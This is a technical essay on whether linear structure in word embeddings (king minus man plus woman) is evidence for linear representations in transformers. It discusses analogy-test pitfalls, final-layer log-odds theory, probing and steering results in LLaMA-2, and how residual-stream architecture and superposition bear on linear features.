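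Some relations in BATS cannot have a constant offset in any model. Synonymy works in both directions, so the offset from sofa to couch would have to equal the offset from couch to sofa, which is its negative. This is possible only if the offset is zero and the two words have identical vectors. Many-to-one relations have a similar problem. If adding the same offset to Sacramento and to Los Angeles gave exactly California, the two cities would need identical vectors. A low score on BATS therefore shows only that the vectors don't encode the information as a constant offset, and they may still contain it in another form.

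The high scores on the Google set are also misleading, for a different reason. The usual software refuses to return any of the three words in the question. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, explains the consequences with the question "debug is to debugging as scream is to what?". Suppose that the relevant words have these vectors:

| Word | Vector |
|---|---|
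| debug | (0, 10) |
| debugging | (1, 10) |
| scream | (10, 0) |
| screaming | (10, 1) |
| yell | (13, 2) |

The offset from debug to debugging is (1, 0), and the offset from scream to screaming is (0, 1). They are at right angles, so the relation has no constant offset. Adding the first offset to scream gives (11, 0). The closest word to that point is scream, at a distance of 1, but the software excludes it. The next closest is screaming, at 1.4, while yell is 2.8 away. The software gets the right answer, but only because screaming is the nearest neighbour of scream. Subtracting the offset would also give screaming, since (9, 0) is closer to screaming than to yell.

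Linzen measured the size of this effect with skip-gram vectors on the Google set. When the words in the question were allowed as answers, the method returned the third word (scream, in the example) 93% of the time and the second word (debugging) another 5%. With those words excluded, average accuracy was 60%. Returning the nearest neighbour of the third word was right about 24% of the time overall and 70% of the time on plurals. Subtracting the offset instead of adding it was still right 45% of the time on plurals.

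The 93% implies that for most of Linzen's questions, the two offsets either pointed in clearly different directions or differed considerably in length. If all word vectors have the same length, as in Mikolov and colleagues' method, and the two offsets are equally long, then the starting word, the correct answer and the point the arithmetic reaches form a triangle. When the offsets are 60 degrees apart, the triangle is equilateral, and at any larger angle the point lies closer to the starting word than to the correct answer. With constant offsets, the arithmetic would land exactly on the right word, and the software would not need to exclude anything.

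A constant offset should also work equally well backwards. When Linzen reversed the questions, accuracy fell by 11 percentage points on average. It fell from 69% to 17% for US cities and their states, which is unsurprising because many cities share a state. But accuracy also fell from 90% to 53% for well-known capitals, which pair one-to-one with countries.

Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2020), in *Fair Is Better than Sensational*, repeated the test with a widely used set of word2vec vectors. When they allowed the question's own words as answers, average accuracy fell from 71% to 21%, and king minus man plus woman gave king. They were mainly concerned with studies that use analogies to detect social bias. "He is to doctor as she is to nurse" became a classic example, but the software could not return "doctor" because the word was in the question. When they removed that restriction,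 it returned "doctor". They argue that this method is not a good way to measure bias in word vectors, but they do not deny that the bias exists.

Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, object to analogies both as a benchmark and as a model of how word vectors represent relations. They show that the offset method and two better-performing alternatives all depend on how similar the words' vectors already are.

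The 2013 scores may have the same problem. Mikolov and colleagues' formula searches the whole vocabulary, but they do not say whether their program left out the words in the question. It probably did, because the method rarely succeeds without that step.

The offsets are still more than an artefact of the scoring. In Linzen's tests, the offset method beat the nearest-neighbour method on every relation, by 36 points on average. It also beat, by 29 points, a version that added "debugging" to "scream" without subtracting "debug". Subtracting "debug" helps only if the difference between the two example words carries information about the other pair. So word pairs in the same relation often share part of their offset, but less than an exact parallelogram would require.

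### Who drew the inference

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which popularised the phrase "linear representation hypothesis", uses word vectors as evidence for the hypothesis. They come first in its list of motivating observations, with king minus man plus woman as the example. It cites the 2013 paper on the recurrent network for this, not word2vec, and adds a "but see" reference to Levy and Goldberg's experiment with untrained count vectors.

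Elhage and colleagues are cautious about the hypothesis, writing that it "isn't a trivial claim" and that it is not obvious what structure to expect in a network's representations. Besides word vectors, their evidence includes vector arithmetic in generative adversarial networks, which produce images from a list of random numbers, and single neurons in recurrent and image networks that respond to a recognisable property of the input. A neuron is a special case of a direction, since its activity is the hidden layer's value along one axis. They acknowledge that some researchers doubt the results on neurons. But these results come from hidden layers, so they bear more directly on a transformer's hidden states than word vectors, which are a table of input weights. Elhage and colleagues also argue from the architecture of neural networks, in which most of the computation is linear.

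Elhage and colleagues move from the offset claim to the direction claim when they use the word-vector result. They write that gender and royalty appear to correspond to directions in word embeddings, and that this makes the arithmetic with king and queen possible. Researchers had tested the arithmetic, not the directions, and it had only partly worked. The directions are an interpretation of the arithmetic, though a natural one, since both would follow if a word's vector were a sum of one vector per attribute.

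"Toy Models of Superposition" groups word embeddings with the transformer's residual stream because in both cases the architecture does not single out particular coordinates. One could rotate the whole space and undo the rotation in the weights that read from it, and the model would behave identically. This explains why researchers look for directions in the residual stream instead of inspecting it one coordinate at a time, but it gives no reason to think that the directions are there.

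*Mech Interp Puzzle 2* tests whether the word2vec picture holds for the token embeddings of a language model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. It averages the difference between the vectors of countries and their capitals, using only single-token names. This average explained 18.58% of the variance for countries not used to compute it, compared with 0.25% for a random vector. So the token embeddings contain something like an offset, but a weak one. According to the post, word2vec itself should come closer to 100%, though Linzen's results suggest that real word2vec vectors also fall well short of a constant offset.

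The same post reports that a linear regression on the token embeddings cleanly recovers the number of characters in each token. A reader then removed this direction from the embeddings of Pythia-70M, a small open model that can keep lines of text to a roughly constant width. This barely changed where the model predicted line breaks, though a reply reports that a similar intervention had a large effect in a different model. A model does not always depend on a direction that researchers can find, even in its token embeddings, the part of a transformer most like a table of word vectors.

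Korchinski and colleagues take it as established that large language models have striking linear structure, and call analogies in word embeddings "the natural precursor" to it. They study the simple models to understand linear representations in general, so they use word vectors to explain a finding about transformers, not to predict it. Their explanation could be right even if predicting linear structure in transformers from word vectors had been a lucky guess, and the existence of that structure doesn't prove the explanation.

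Lee and colleagues make only a historical claim, that the 2013 finding "likely contributed" to the prominence of linear representations. They warn against generalising from one case to another. Evidence that one feature is linear does not show that another is, and evidence from one model does not guarantee the same result in a model with a different architecture or training data.

The argument is that word-embedding models, which are trained on text, came to represent gender, number and similar concepts as directions, so transformers, which are also trained on text, will probably do the same. None of these works states the argument so baldly or relies on it alone. How much the word-vector results add to the other evidence depends on whether the same results would have appeared anyway.

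### Why an expected result is weak evidence

An observation supports a hypothesis to the extent that it is more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second. By Bayes' theorem, multiplying the odds of the hypothesis before the observation by this ratio gives the odds after it.

Let the hypothesis be that networks trained on text, including transformers, generally represent concepts as directions. Suppose that someone in 2013 thought it as likely to be true as false. The following probabilities are purely illustrative, since nobody has measured them:

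| Observation | Probability if the hypothesis is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Even odds move to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offsets in GloVe or skip-gram | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 51% |
| Offsets in the recurrent network's input weights | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2.00 | 67% |

The first row has two high probabilities because log-bilinear models turn matching ratios into constant offsets regardless of what other networks do. Linear regression is an extreme case of the same problem. It fits a straight line even to data that lie on a curve, so the line's straightness is no evidence that the data are linear. Word vectors are a less extreme case because the matching ratios have to be present in the text. Finding no offsets was therefore possible, and would have been more informative. Using the same numbers, the probabilities of finding no offsets are 0.05 and 0.10, so that result would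 lower a probability of 50% to 33%.

Repeating the experiment adds little evidence either. Ten successful tests of skip-gram and GloVe on English text are not independent, because the same equations and largely the same word statistics produce all of them. After the first success the others were almost certain, so all ten together leave the probability close to 51%. Ten independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.06, would raise it from 50% to about 63%.

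The recurrent network gets a higher ratio in the table because its equations do not imply constant offsets. Collobert and Weston's vectors scored poorly, which suggests that a neural network could fail the test. But the ratio of 2 is debatable. If the recurrent network's sigmoid was close to linear in practice, offsets were fairly likely anyway, and the second probability should be higher. Raising it from 0.30 to 0.50 reduces the ratio to 1.2, which moves even odds to only 55%.

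The ratio also depends on which part of the transformer the hypothesis is about. The recurrent network is a fairly close precedent for token embeddings, since it and the transformer both have a table of input vectors that feeds into a nonlinear network. It is a more distant precedent for the hidden states of a middle layer, so the ratio should be smaller there.

Someone undecided in 2013 could therefore reasonably have leaned towards the hypothesis after reading about the recurrent network. The same result was more impressive in word2vec and GloVe, whose vectors did most to make the idea popular, but they were weaker evidence for it and should hardly have made that person more confident.

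### A possible common cause

The shallow models could still be informative if transformers share whatever produces the offsets. The known mechanism behind the offsets would then be a reason to expect something similar in transformers, rather than an objection. The calculation above leaves out this possibility because it treats the log-bilinear form as a peculiarity of skip-gram and GloVe that makes their offsets uninteresting.

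Suppose that predicting words with a softmax over dot products tends to make representations linear. Then skip-gram's offsets are unsurprising, and so are linear representations in any other network that predicts words this way. The case for expecting linear structure in transformers would rest on an analysis of this mechanism, with word vectors as one example, and would also need to show that the mechanism affects the part of the transformer in question.

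There are three main candidates for such a cause:

- **The next-token objective.** A transformer's output step, like skip-gram, applies a softmax to dot products of learned vectors.
- **Linear reading and writing.** Skip-gram uses a word's vector only through dot products, and a transformer's layers read from and write to the residual stream linearly.
- **Shared text statistics.** Both kinds of model learn from text in which, for many pairs of words, the ratios roughly match.

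For the first two candidates, the objective and the architecture, the word-vector experiments mainly illustrate what the equations of shallow models already imply. The statistics of text, however, have to be measured, and word vectors provided evidence that many relations produce regular patterns in how often words occur together. A transformer trained on similar text is exposed to the same patterns, whether or not it represents them as directions.

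## What next-token training implies for a transformer's final layer

To see what the next-token objective implies, let h(x) be a transformer's last hidden state after it has read the text x, and let u(y) be the unembedding's vector for token y. The log-probability that y comes next is

log p(y | x) = h(x) · u(y) − log Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of exp(h(x) · u(w)) over every token w in the vocabulary. This is log-bilinear in h and u, just as in skip-gram. The formula constrains how hidden states and unembedding vectors fit together at the output, not how the many nonlinear layers get from the text to h(x).

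### Equal odds and parallel differences

Subtracting one token's equation from another's, for the same text, removes Z(x):

h(x) · [u(queen) − u(king)] = log [p(queen | x) / p(king | x)]

Suppose that the odds of queen to king equal the odds of woman to man after every text. Then

h(x) · [(u(queen) − u(king)) − (u(woman) − u(man))] = 0 for every x

so the two differences agree in every direction that hidden states span. The algebra is the same as for GloVe, with whole texts in place of context words. The differences may still disagree in a direction that no hidden state reaches, since this never affects a probability.

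For example, suppose that a model has three dimensions and assigns these odds:

| Text so far | Hidden state | queen : king | woman : man |
|---|---|---|---|
| She was a | (1, 1, 0) | 4 : 1 | 4 : 1 |
| He was a | (−1, 1, 0) | 1 : 4 | 1 : 4 |
| The bees fed their | (0, 0, 1) | 20 : 1 | 1 : 1 |

If we leave out the bees for now, a difference (a, b, c) has to satisfy a + b = 1.39 and −a + b = −1.39, because the log of 4 is 1.39. The only solution for both pairs of words is a = 1.39 and b = 0, and c can be anything.

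The text about bees requires c, the third coordinate, to be log 20, or 3.00, for queen minus king and 0 for woman minus man. The differences are now (1.39, 0, 3.00) and (1.39, 0, 0), which point 65 degrees apart. The hidden state for the bees must also lie outside the plane of the other two hidden states, because the differences agree within that plane and any state there would give both pairs the same odds.

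Differences can also be parallel without being equal. If the odds of "woman" to "man" were 16:1 in the texts about "she" and 1:16 in the texts about "he", the log-odds would be twice those of "queen" to "king", and the difference would be twice as long in the same direction. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) proves the general rule that, in the part of the space that affects the output, two differences are parallel exactly when their log-odds are proportional across all texts.

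The log-odds between any two tokens are a linear function of h(x) in every transformer, even an untrained one, so we can expect some linearity at the final layer without any evidence. But for a single gender direction to work for king and queen as well as for man and woman, the odds for the two pairs must also rise and fall together.

### From word pairs to probes and steering vectors

Park and colleagues work out what follows if such a direction exists. They define a concept as something that can change on its own, such as the next word's gender or language, and specify it by pairs of words that differ only in that respect. The subspace notion of linearity holds if, for every pair, the difference between the two words' unembedding vectors is a positive multiple of the same direction g.

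The measurement notion follows from this. Since u(queen) − u(king) = α g for some positive number α, the log-odds of queen to king are α h(x) · g. The same direction g works for man and woman or for the French words roi and reine, though α may differ. This connects the offset claim to linear probes on the hidden state that precedes the word. The earlier example of four words on a line, where a constant offset did not allow a probe, is consistent with this because that probe had to classify the word vectors themselves.

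The unembedding direction g also isolates a concept better than a trained probe does. If French texts were disproportionately about men, a probe trained to detect French could partly rely on signs of gender. This wouldn't affect g, because g comes from word pairs that differ only in language.

For the intervention notion, Park and colleagues consider pairs of texts such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". If the final hidden states of all such pairs differ along one direction s, then adding s to a hidden state raises the odds of female words. It should not change the odds for causally separable concepts, meaning those that can vary independently, so s must be at right angles to their reading directions. Gender and a switch from English to French are causally separable, since every combination has a word (king, queen, roi, reine), but switching from English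 to French and switching from English to Russian are not, since one word cannot do both.

The reading direction g and the steering direction s can differ, as in the example of cat and happy. Garg and colleagues prove that the two can even be almost at right angles, but not if all these vectors have lengths close to 1.

### Why angles depend on the coordinates

Comparing g with s, or gender with French, raises a problem because the training objective does not determine angles. Suppose that a two-dimensional model reads gender along (1, 0) and French along (0, 1). Now replace every unembedding vector (a, b) by (a + b, b) and every hidden state (p, q) by (p, q − p). The dot products do not change:

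(a + b) · p + b · (q − p) = a · p + b · q

The model makes exactly the same predictions as before. But its reading direction for French is now (1, 1), which is 45 degrees from the one for gender instead of 90. The steering direction for gender changes from (1, 0) to (1, −1), because steering directions transform the same way hidden states do.

Multiplying the output word vectors by any invertible matrix A leaves the model's predictions unchanged, provided that the hidden states are multiplied by the inverse of A's transpose. Parallel differences stay parallel, exact parallelograms remain parallelograms, a linear probe becomes another linear probe, and an affine map between hidden states becomes another affine map. Angles, lengths and nearest neighbours can change. The usual analogy test picks the nearest word by angle, so this change of coordinates could alter a model's score without altering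 any of its predictions.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) points out that probes and steering vectors transform differently under a linear change of coordinates, though programs store both as lists of numbers of the same length. Measuring the angle between them, or using a probe's weights as a steering vector, therefore assumes a particular geometry.

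Park and colleagues choose a geometry in which causally separable concepts are at right angles. They replace the ordinary dot product a · b with a · M b, where M is a symmetric matrix, and call the result a causal inner product. In the example, the matrix is

M = [[1, −1], [−1, 2]]

Multiplying the gender direction (1, 0) by M gives its steering direction, (1, −1). Multiplying the French direction (1, 1) by M gives its steering direction, (0, 1), which is at right angles to the gender direction (1, 0). Park and colleagues prove that a causal inner product converts reading directions into steering directions in this way whenever there are enough separable concepts to span the space. The inner product therefore connects the subspace, measurement and intervention notions of linear representation.

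To estimate M in a real model, they assume that knowing a random word's value on one concept helps little in predicting its value on a separable one. They therefore use the inverse of the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, which amounts to rescaling the space until these vectors vary equally in all directions. The assumption still leaves one free number per dimension in M, and they set all of these to 1 for simplicity.

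### Tests on LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in the seven-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA-2. Twenty-two came from BATS, four were pairs of languages, and one contrasted common words with rarer synonyms. For each word pair, they estimated the concept's direction from the other pairs and measured how far the difference between the remaining pair's vectors pointed along it. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts, these differences were clearly more aligned with the concept's direction than those of 100,000 random word pairs.

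They also used the direction from French to Spanish words as a probe on the final hidden states of random French and Spanish Wikipedia passages. That direction separated the two languages, but the gender direction did not.

In the steering test, the model's top continuation of "Long live the" was "king". Adding more of the gender steering vector changed the top word to "Queen" and then "queen", and "king" fell out of the top five. For the prompt "In a monarchy, the ruler usually is a", the top word changed from "king" to "her" and then "woman", with "queen" in second place.

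The rise of "queen" relative to "king" was nearly guaranteed. Adding M g changes their log-odds by (u(queen) − u(king)) · M g, which is positive whenever the pair's difference aligns with g, and the word-pair test had already found that it does. A more informative result is that steering on gender hardly changed the odds of "King" to "king", which differ only in capitalisation.

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) object to that result and to the finding that most separable concepts were nearly at right angles, arguing that such orthogonality is trivial in high-dimensional spaces. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions is typically about 1/√d. LLaMA-2's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, so the cosine is about 0.016 and the angle is within about a degree of 90. Almost any two concepts, including meaningless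 ones, would pass the test. Lee and colleagues add that the rescaling step can itself make random vectors nearly orthogonal.

Some related concepts, such as the switches from French to German and from French to Spanish, were not orthogonal. But if three words have random vectors of equal length, the differences from one word to the other two have a cosine of about 0.5 because they share that word. At least part of this pattern could therefore arise without semantic structure.

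The objection does not affect the evidence that the differences between a concept's paired words point the same way. Random differences are almost never aligned in high dimensions, so this result is harder to get by chance. Park and colleagues also compared it with random pairs. Their measurements are stronger evidence for parallel differences in LLaMA-2's unembedding than for a special geometry of separable concepts.

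### Could training itself align the differences?

Park and colleagues start from parallel differences without explaining why they arise. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation based on a simplified model of text. In this model, every token stands for one combination of yes-or-no concepts, such as royal and female. A text settles some of the next token's concepts and leaves others open. For instance, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the next word is royal but not whether it is female. The probabilities of the open concepts depend only on the settled ones.

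The log-odds theorem assumes that the model gives the same odds of male to female in every text that leaves gender open, whatever the other concepts are. The differences between the output vectors of male and female word pairs are then all parallel, at least within the space spanned by the hidden states of those texts. The assumption holds if concepts are statistically independent.

This condition is stricter than the one in the queen and king example, where the odds could change from text to text as long as they changed for both pairs. Jiang and colleagues call it "stringent" to require matching log-odds in every context. The theorem also leaves out texts that settle gender, because the wrong gender then has zero probability and the logarithm is undefined.

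A separate theorem about gradient descent, the standard way to train a network by repeated small adjustments, covers those texts. It keeps the hidden states fixed and trains only the unembedding vectors. Take one text that requires a female word and one that requires a male word, and let Δ be the difference between the vectors for a female word and its male counterpart. Training tries to minimise

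exp(−Δ · h_female) + exp(Δ · h_male)

and repeats this for every pair of words. No finite Δ reaches zero, so Δ keeps growing. Each step adds some multiple of h_female and subtracts some multiple of h_male, whichever pair Δ belongs to. An earlier result on classifiers implies that its direction converges to the one that separates the two hidden states by the widest margin. This direction depends only on the hidden states, so all the pairs end up parallel.

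Suppose h_female is (1, 1) and h_male is (−1, 1). The difference from king to queen starts at (0, 1) and the difference from man to woman starts at (0, −1), so they point in opposite directions. Training with very small steps brings them to about (3, 0.06) and (3, −0.06), which are 2 degrees apart and close to the widest-margin direction, (1, 0).

This mechanism does not require matching odds, so it is an alternative to the explanation from text statistics. But it describes only the part of training in which texts settle a single concept completely. The differences also grow slowly. In the example, going from length 3 to length 6 takes about 20 times as many steps as reaching length 3.

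*Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) analyses gradient descent on ordinary next-token data, also with fixed hidden states. In such data, "doctor" and "lawyer" may both occur after "She is excellent at her role as a", while "run" never does. If the model has enough dimensions to fit the data, training matches the log-odds among the tokens that occur. It also pushes the scores of the other tokens down without limit, in the direction that separates them from the occurring tokens by the widest margin. So both of Jiang and colleagues' mechanisms operate in this setting. For tokens that occur after the same context, parallel differences still require proportional odds in the text.

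Jiang and colleagues also prove a version in which the hidden states and unembedding vectors are trained together. If the vectors start at right angles to each other with equal lengths, which is nearly true of random vectors in high dimensions, the steering direction converges to the reading direction. But each text's hidden state is still a free vector from a lookup table, not the output of a transformer.

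Their simulations use lookup tables too. They generated random dependencies among three to seven concepts and trained a model to predict the hidden values. The average cosine between differences for the same concept was at least 0.97, both among unembedding vectors and among hidden states, although nothing forced the odds to match. This suggests that the condition in the log-odds theorem is not necessary. However, the vocabulary had at most 128 tokens and contained every combination of concepts, a regular structure that real language lacks. The result still held in further runs that left out some combinations and contexts.

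In LLaMA-2, the average difference between the final hidden states of French sentences and their Spanish counterparts aligned better with the unembedding directions for related language pairs than with those for unrelated concepts. The alignment was much weaker than in the simulations. The paper attributes this to the complexity of real language, and suggests that some concepts may need more than one dimension.

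### What identical predictions imply

Two networks could make the same predictions with different final-layer vectors. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, show how little these vectors can differ. If models 1 and 2 give the same probabilities, they also give the same log-odds for any tokens a and b:

h₁(x) · [u₁(a) − u₁(b)] = h₂(x) · [u₂(a) − u₂(b)]

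If the vectors have d dimensions, d pairs of tokens whose differences are linearly independent in both models give d linear equations for h₁(x), with coefficients that do not depend on the text. Solving them gives h₁(x) = A h₂(x), with the same invertible matrix A for every text. The diversity condition is the requirement that enough independent differences exist, which takes at least d + 1 tokens.

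This linear relation holds between two models, not between a model and a concept. If one model arranged the days of the week in a circle, a second model with the same predictions would have to arrange them in a circle or an ellipse, not on a straight line.

Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences, fitting linear maps to align the hidden states of each pair of models. The last layers matched better than the three earlier layers they tested. The theorem does not strictly apply, because the four models differ in width and do not make identical predictions, but it would lead one to expect this result.

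Marconato and colleagues extend the theorem to models of different widths and drop the diversity condition. Without that condition, part of a hidden state may have no effect on the output. For example, if the third coordinate of every unembedding vector is 1, the third coordinate of the hidden state adds the same amount to every score, and the softmax cancels it. Another model could have any value in that coordinate and still make the same predictions. Marconato and colleagues prove that two models agree on all probabilities exactly when suitable invertible linear maps connect the parts of their vectors that affect the output.

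This determines which linear properties such models must share. Marconato and colleagues focus on a form of the map claim in which adding a question to a text applies an affine map to the final hidden state. If this holds for "Is the text written in English?", a linear probe can predict the odds of "yes" to "no" from the hidden state before the question. (The LRE measurements instead start from a subject's state in an intermediate layer.) If the map involves only the parts of the vectors that affect the output, either all models with the same predictions have this property or none do. The same is true of parallel differences within those parts. Under the diversity condition, those parts make up the whole space.

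Parallel differences in the final layer therefore depend only on the model's predictions. A lookup table with one vector per text would have the same parallel differences as a deep transformer that made the same predictions. The transformer's layers allow it to make good predictions for texts outside its training data, but they give no further reason to expect parallel differences at the output.

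The theorem does not show that any model has a given property, and Marconato and colleagues leave open why linear properties arise. They note that published plots show parallel differences across the whole space, which identical predictions alone would not guarantee. Possible reasons include the choice of width, which may satisfy the diversity condition, and tendencies of the training algorithm or the architecture.

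### Why the middle layers are different

The theorems do not extend to an intermediate layer, where the log-odds are

F(h_mid(x)) · [u(a) − u(b)]

where F stands for the remaining layers, simplified here to a function of one hidden state. Since F is nonlinear, the log-odds no longer have to be a linear function of the hidden state.

Suppose one network's middle layer stores a number between 0 and 1 along one direction. Another network could store the number as a position on three-quarters of a circle, and its later layers could convert it back to a position along one direction. The two networks would have identical final layers and predictions, but no linear probe could recover the number from the second network's middle layer.

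Yet according to Lee and colleagues, probing and steering for sentiment and toxicity work best in the middle of the network and get worse towards the end. Probes for the locations of places and the dates of events stop improving about halfway through. The highly accurate probe of the Othello model read the fourth of the model's seven layers. Studies that found curved representations found them most often in the last layer, where the theory should hold best.

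Part of the mismatch may come from the choice of features. The formula guarantees a linear readout for the odds between tokens, but experimenters usually look for broader properties, such as whether a statement is true. The final hidden state has to favour the right next token, so a property that does not affect that token need not remain there. Lee and colleagues cite work by Skean and others that uses information theory, geometry and stability to explain why middle layers often give better representations, but that work does not explain why those representations should be linear.

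Steering at the last layer is also limited because adding a vector s to h(x) raises the score of token y by s · u(y), which is the same after every text. This can favour French words or female words, but it cannot make an answer more sycophantic if the words that flatter the user depend on what the user has said. A vector added in a middle layer passes through the remaining layers, which can turn it into different word choices in different contexts. This could explain why steering works better in middle layers, but not why probes also work better there.

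*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) proposes that linear structure arises wherever a transformer reads information through a linear step. Such steps include the unembedding and parts of attention, so this argument could apply to the middle layers, unlike one based on the softmax formula.

Their experiment tested the output step by training a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97 with a small nonlinear network in place of the unembedding. In one run the model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same hidden states reached about 20%. In other runs the model arranged the numbers in a circular pattern, and the probe succeeded. With an ordinary unembedding, the model could have reached 95% accuracy only if a linear readout could recover the answer. So learning the task by gradient descent does not by itself produce linearly readable states.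 This result is consistent with Jiang and colleagues' theorems, which assume the dot products that the experiment removed. The experiment did not test the middle layers, where any similar pressure toward linear structure would have to come from how later layers read the residual stream.

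## What linear reading and writing imply for the intermediate layers

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Every component reads the stream through a matrix, so a single multiplication can pick out a feature that lies along a direction. Because this argument for directions in the middle layers does not depend on the output softmax, it applies at any depth, unlike the theorems about the final layer.

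### One feature's path through a layer

Suppose a neuron in an early feed-forward network responds to French text. The network's output matrix has one column per neuron, and the layer multiplies this neuron's column by its activation and adds the result to the stream, so French text always contributes a multiple of the same vector. That contribution stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it by adding the negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do this, perhaps to free up space.

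Before the next component reads the stream, layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries from each entry and divides by their standard deviation. It then multiplies each entry by one learned number and adds another. Elhage and colleagues point out that all these steps except the division form a fixed affine map, which can be merged into the matrix that follows. The division is not affine because the standard deviation depends on the whole vector.

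Take a stream with only four entries. French text affects the first two, other content affects the last two, and a later neuron reads French with the weights (0.5, −0.5, 0, 0). Leaving out the learned numbers, normalisation has these effects:

| Stream | Neuron's reading before normalisation | After |
|---|---|---|
| (2, −2, 1, −1) | 2 | 1.26 |
| (4, −4, 2, −2) | 4 | 1.26 |
| (2, −2, 4, −4) | 2 | 0.63 |
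| (20, −20, 4, −4) | 20 | 1.39 |

Normalisation preserves the sign of the reading and the ratio of French to the other content, but it removes the overall length, so the first two streams become identical. It also makes the reading depend on everything else in the stream. A neuron that responds to readings above 1 would detect French in the first row but not in the third, although French contributes the same vector to both. Steering the third stream by making its French component ten times as large (last row) only about doubles the reading, and it shrinks the normalised entries for the other content from 1.26 to 0.28.

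After normalisation, a feed-forward network multiplies the vector by its input matrix and applies a nonlinear function to the result. Attention uses three matrices, called query, key and value. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key determines, through a softmax, how much information moves between them, and the value is the information that moves. For all four matrices, a feature along a direction contributes a fixed vector to the matrix's output, apart from the scaling by normalisation. Elhage and colleagues use this to compute "virtual weights" between distant layers. They multiply an early layer's output matrix by a later layer's input matrix to find how strongly each early neuron directly affects each later one.

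### Why directions are convenient

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al.) argues that linear representations are the natural format for a neural network. They are easy to produce because a neuron's activation grows as its input matches a template more closely, and the layer writes that activation along a fixed direction. This applies to any feature that a single neuron detects, but the combined output of several neurons can also trace a curve.

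Directions are also easy to use. A neuron in any later layer can respond to a feature in one step by giving weight to its direction, which it could not do if the feature were stored in a nonlinear code. In GPT-3, which has 96 layers, the 86 layers after layer 10 can all read a feature that layer 10 has written without decoding it first.

Elhage and colleagues also argue that directions can help a network generalise, a view they associate with Yoshua Bengio. Suppose that an English statement has the hidden state r, that being in French adds f, and that being a question adds q. A French question then has the state r + f + q. If a later neuron has weights w, its reading for French questions follows from its readings for the other three kinds of text:

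w · (r + f + q) = w · (r + f) + w · (r + q) − w · r

If each of the four kinds of text had an unrelated vector, the first three would give no information about the fourth. The number of vectors saved by using one direction per feature also grows quickly with the number of features. Twenty yes-or-no features need only 20 directions but form more than a million combinations, most of which might never occur in training.

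Their remark that the vast majority of a network's arithmetic operations are linear is less persuasive. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, a neuron needs 4,096 multiplications to read the stream and applies its nonlinear function only once, but without that function the whole feed-forward network would reduce to a single matrix.

These arguments are about what is convenient. Elhage and colleagues call it their "intuition" that nonlinear representations are generally inefficient, and they list as an open question whether models can use them effectively. Lee and colleagues consider it largely speculative that networks may prefer to retrieve information "cheaply", an idea they attribute to a 2023 note by Henighan and Olah in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*.

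### The product of two features

A feed-forward network can decode a nonlinear code, so training does not have to produce a linear one. For example, suppose the stream holds two features, a and b, each either +1 or −1, as the point (a, b). If a later layer needs their product, which is +1 when they agree and −1 when they differ, its feed-forward network can decode it from that point.

No linear reading of (a, b) gives the product. The two points where the features agree, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), have the same midpoint, (0, 0), as the two points where they differ. A linear reading at a midpoint is the average of the readings at the two ends, so the average reading is the same whether the features agree or differ. Therefore no cut-off can have the readings at both agreeing points above it and the readings at both differing points below it.

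Two neurons are enough to solve the problem. Let ReLU be the function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero:

| a | b | Product | ReLU(a + b) | ReLU(−a − b) | Sum of the two, minus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The layer can then write the product along a third direction, and every later layer can read a, b and their product linearly. Decoding uses two neurons, delays the feature by one layer, and only has to happen once. For a single feature, this is a small overhead in a network with thousands of neurons per layer. It adds up if thousands of features need decoding, or if a component needs the feature before any layer has decoded it. The architecture therefore biases training towards representing features as directions, but the strength of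 this bias is unknown.

Attention can sometimes use a product without this extra step. Its scores multiply queries by keys, so a score can depend directly on the product of a at one position and b at another. But the product affects only how much one position attends to the other.

Convenience also matters only for features that later components use. If no later layer uses the product, the network gains nothing by representing it as a direction. A linear probe for the product would then find nothing, while a probe with a small hidden layer would recover it perfectly.

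*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short critical essay, goes further and argues that the architecture gives linear methods no special standing. The stream at a late layer is the sum of everything that earlier layers wrote. But adding a vector at layer 10 changes the input and output of every later layer, so the late stream does not simply shift by that vector. The essay also argues against describing layers as linear readers, since a function that begins with a matrix multiplication can still be highly nonlinear.

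This is a good reason not to assume that steering will have predictable effects. It is a weaker objection to the claim that linear features take little computation to access, because that claim concerns only the first step of each component. The essay's objection to linear writing assumes a normalisation after the feed-forward network's output matrix. In the models that Elhage and colleagues describe, normalisation comes before the input matrix, so what the layer writes is exactly a weighted sum of the output matrix's columns. The essay allows that residual connections may make additive functions easier to learn, and concludes that steering and similar methods should be judged by their results.

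### How many features fit

Nonlinear decoding has the advantage of saving space, which is scarce in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. A network can still give each feature its own direction if the directions overlap somewhat, which they call superposition.

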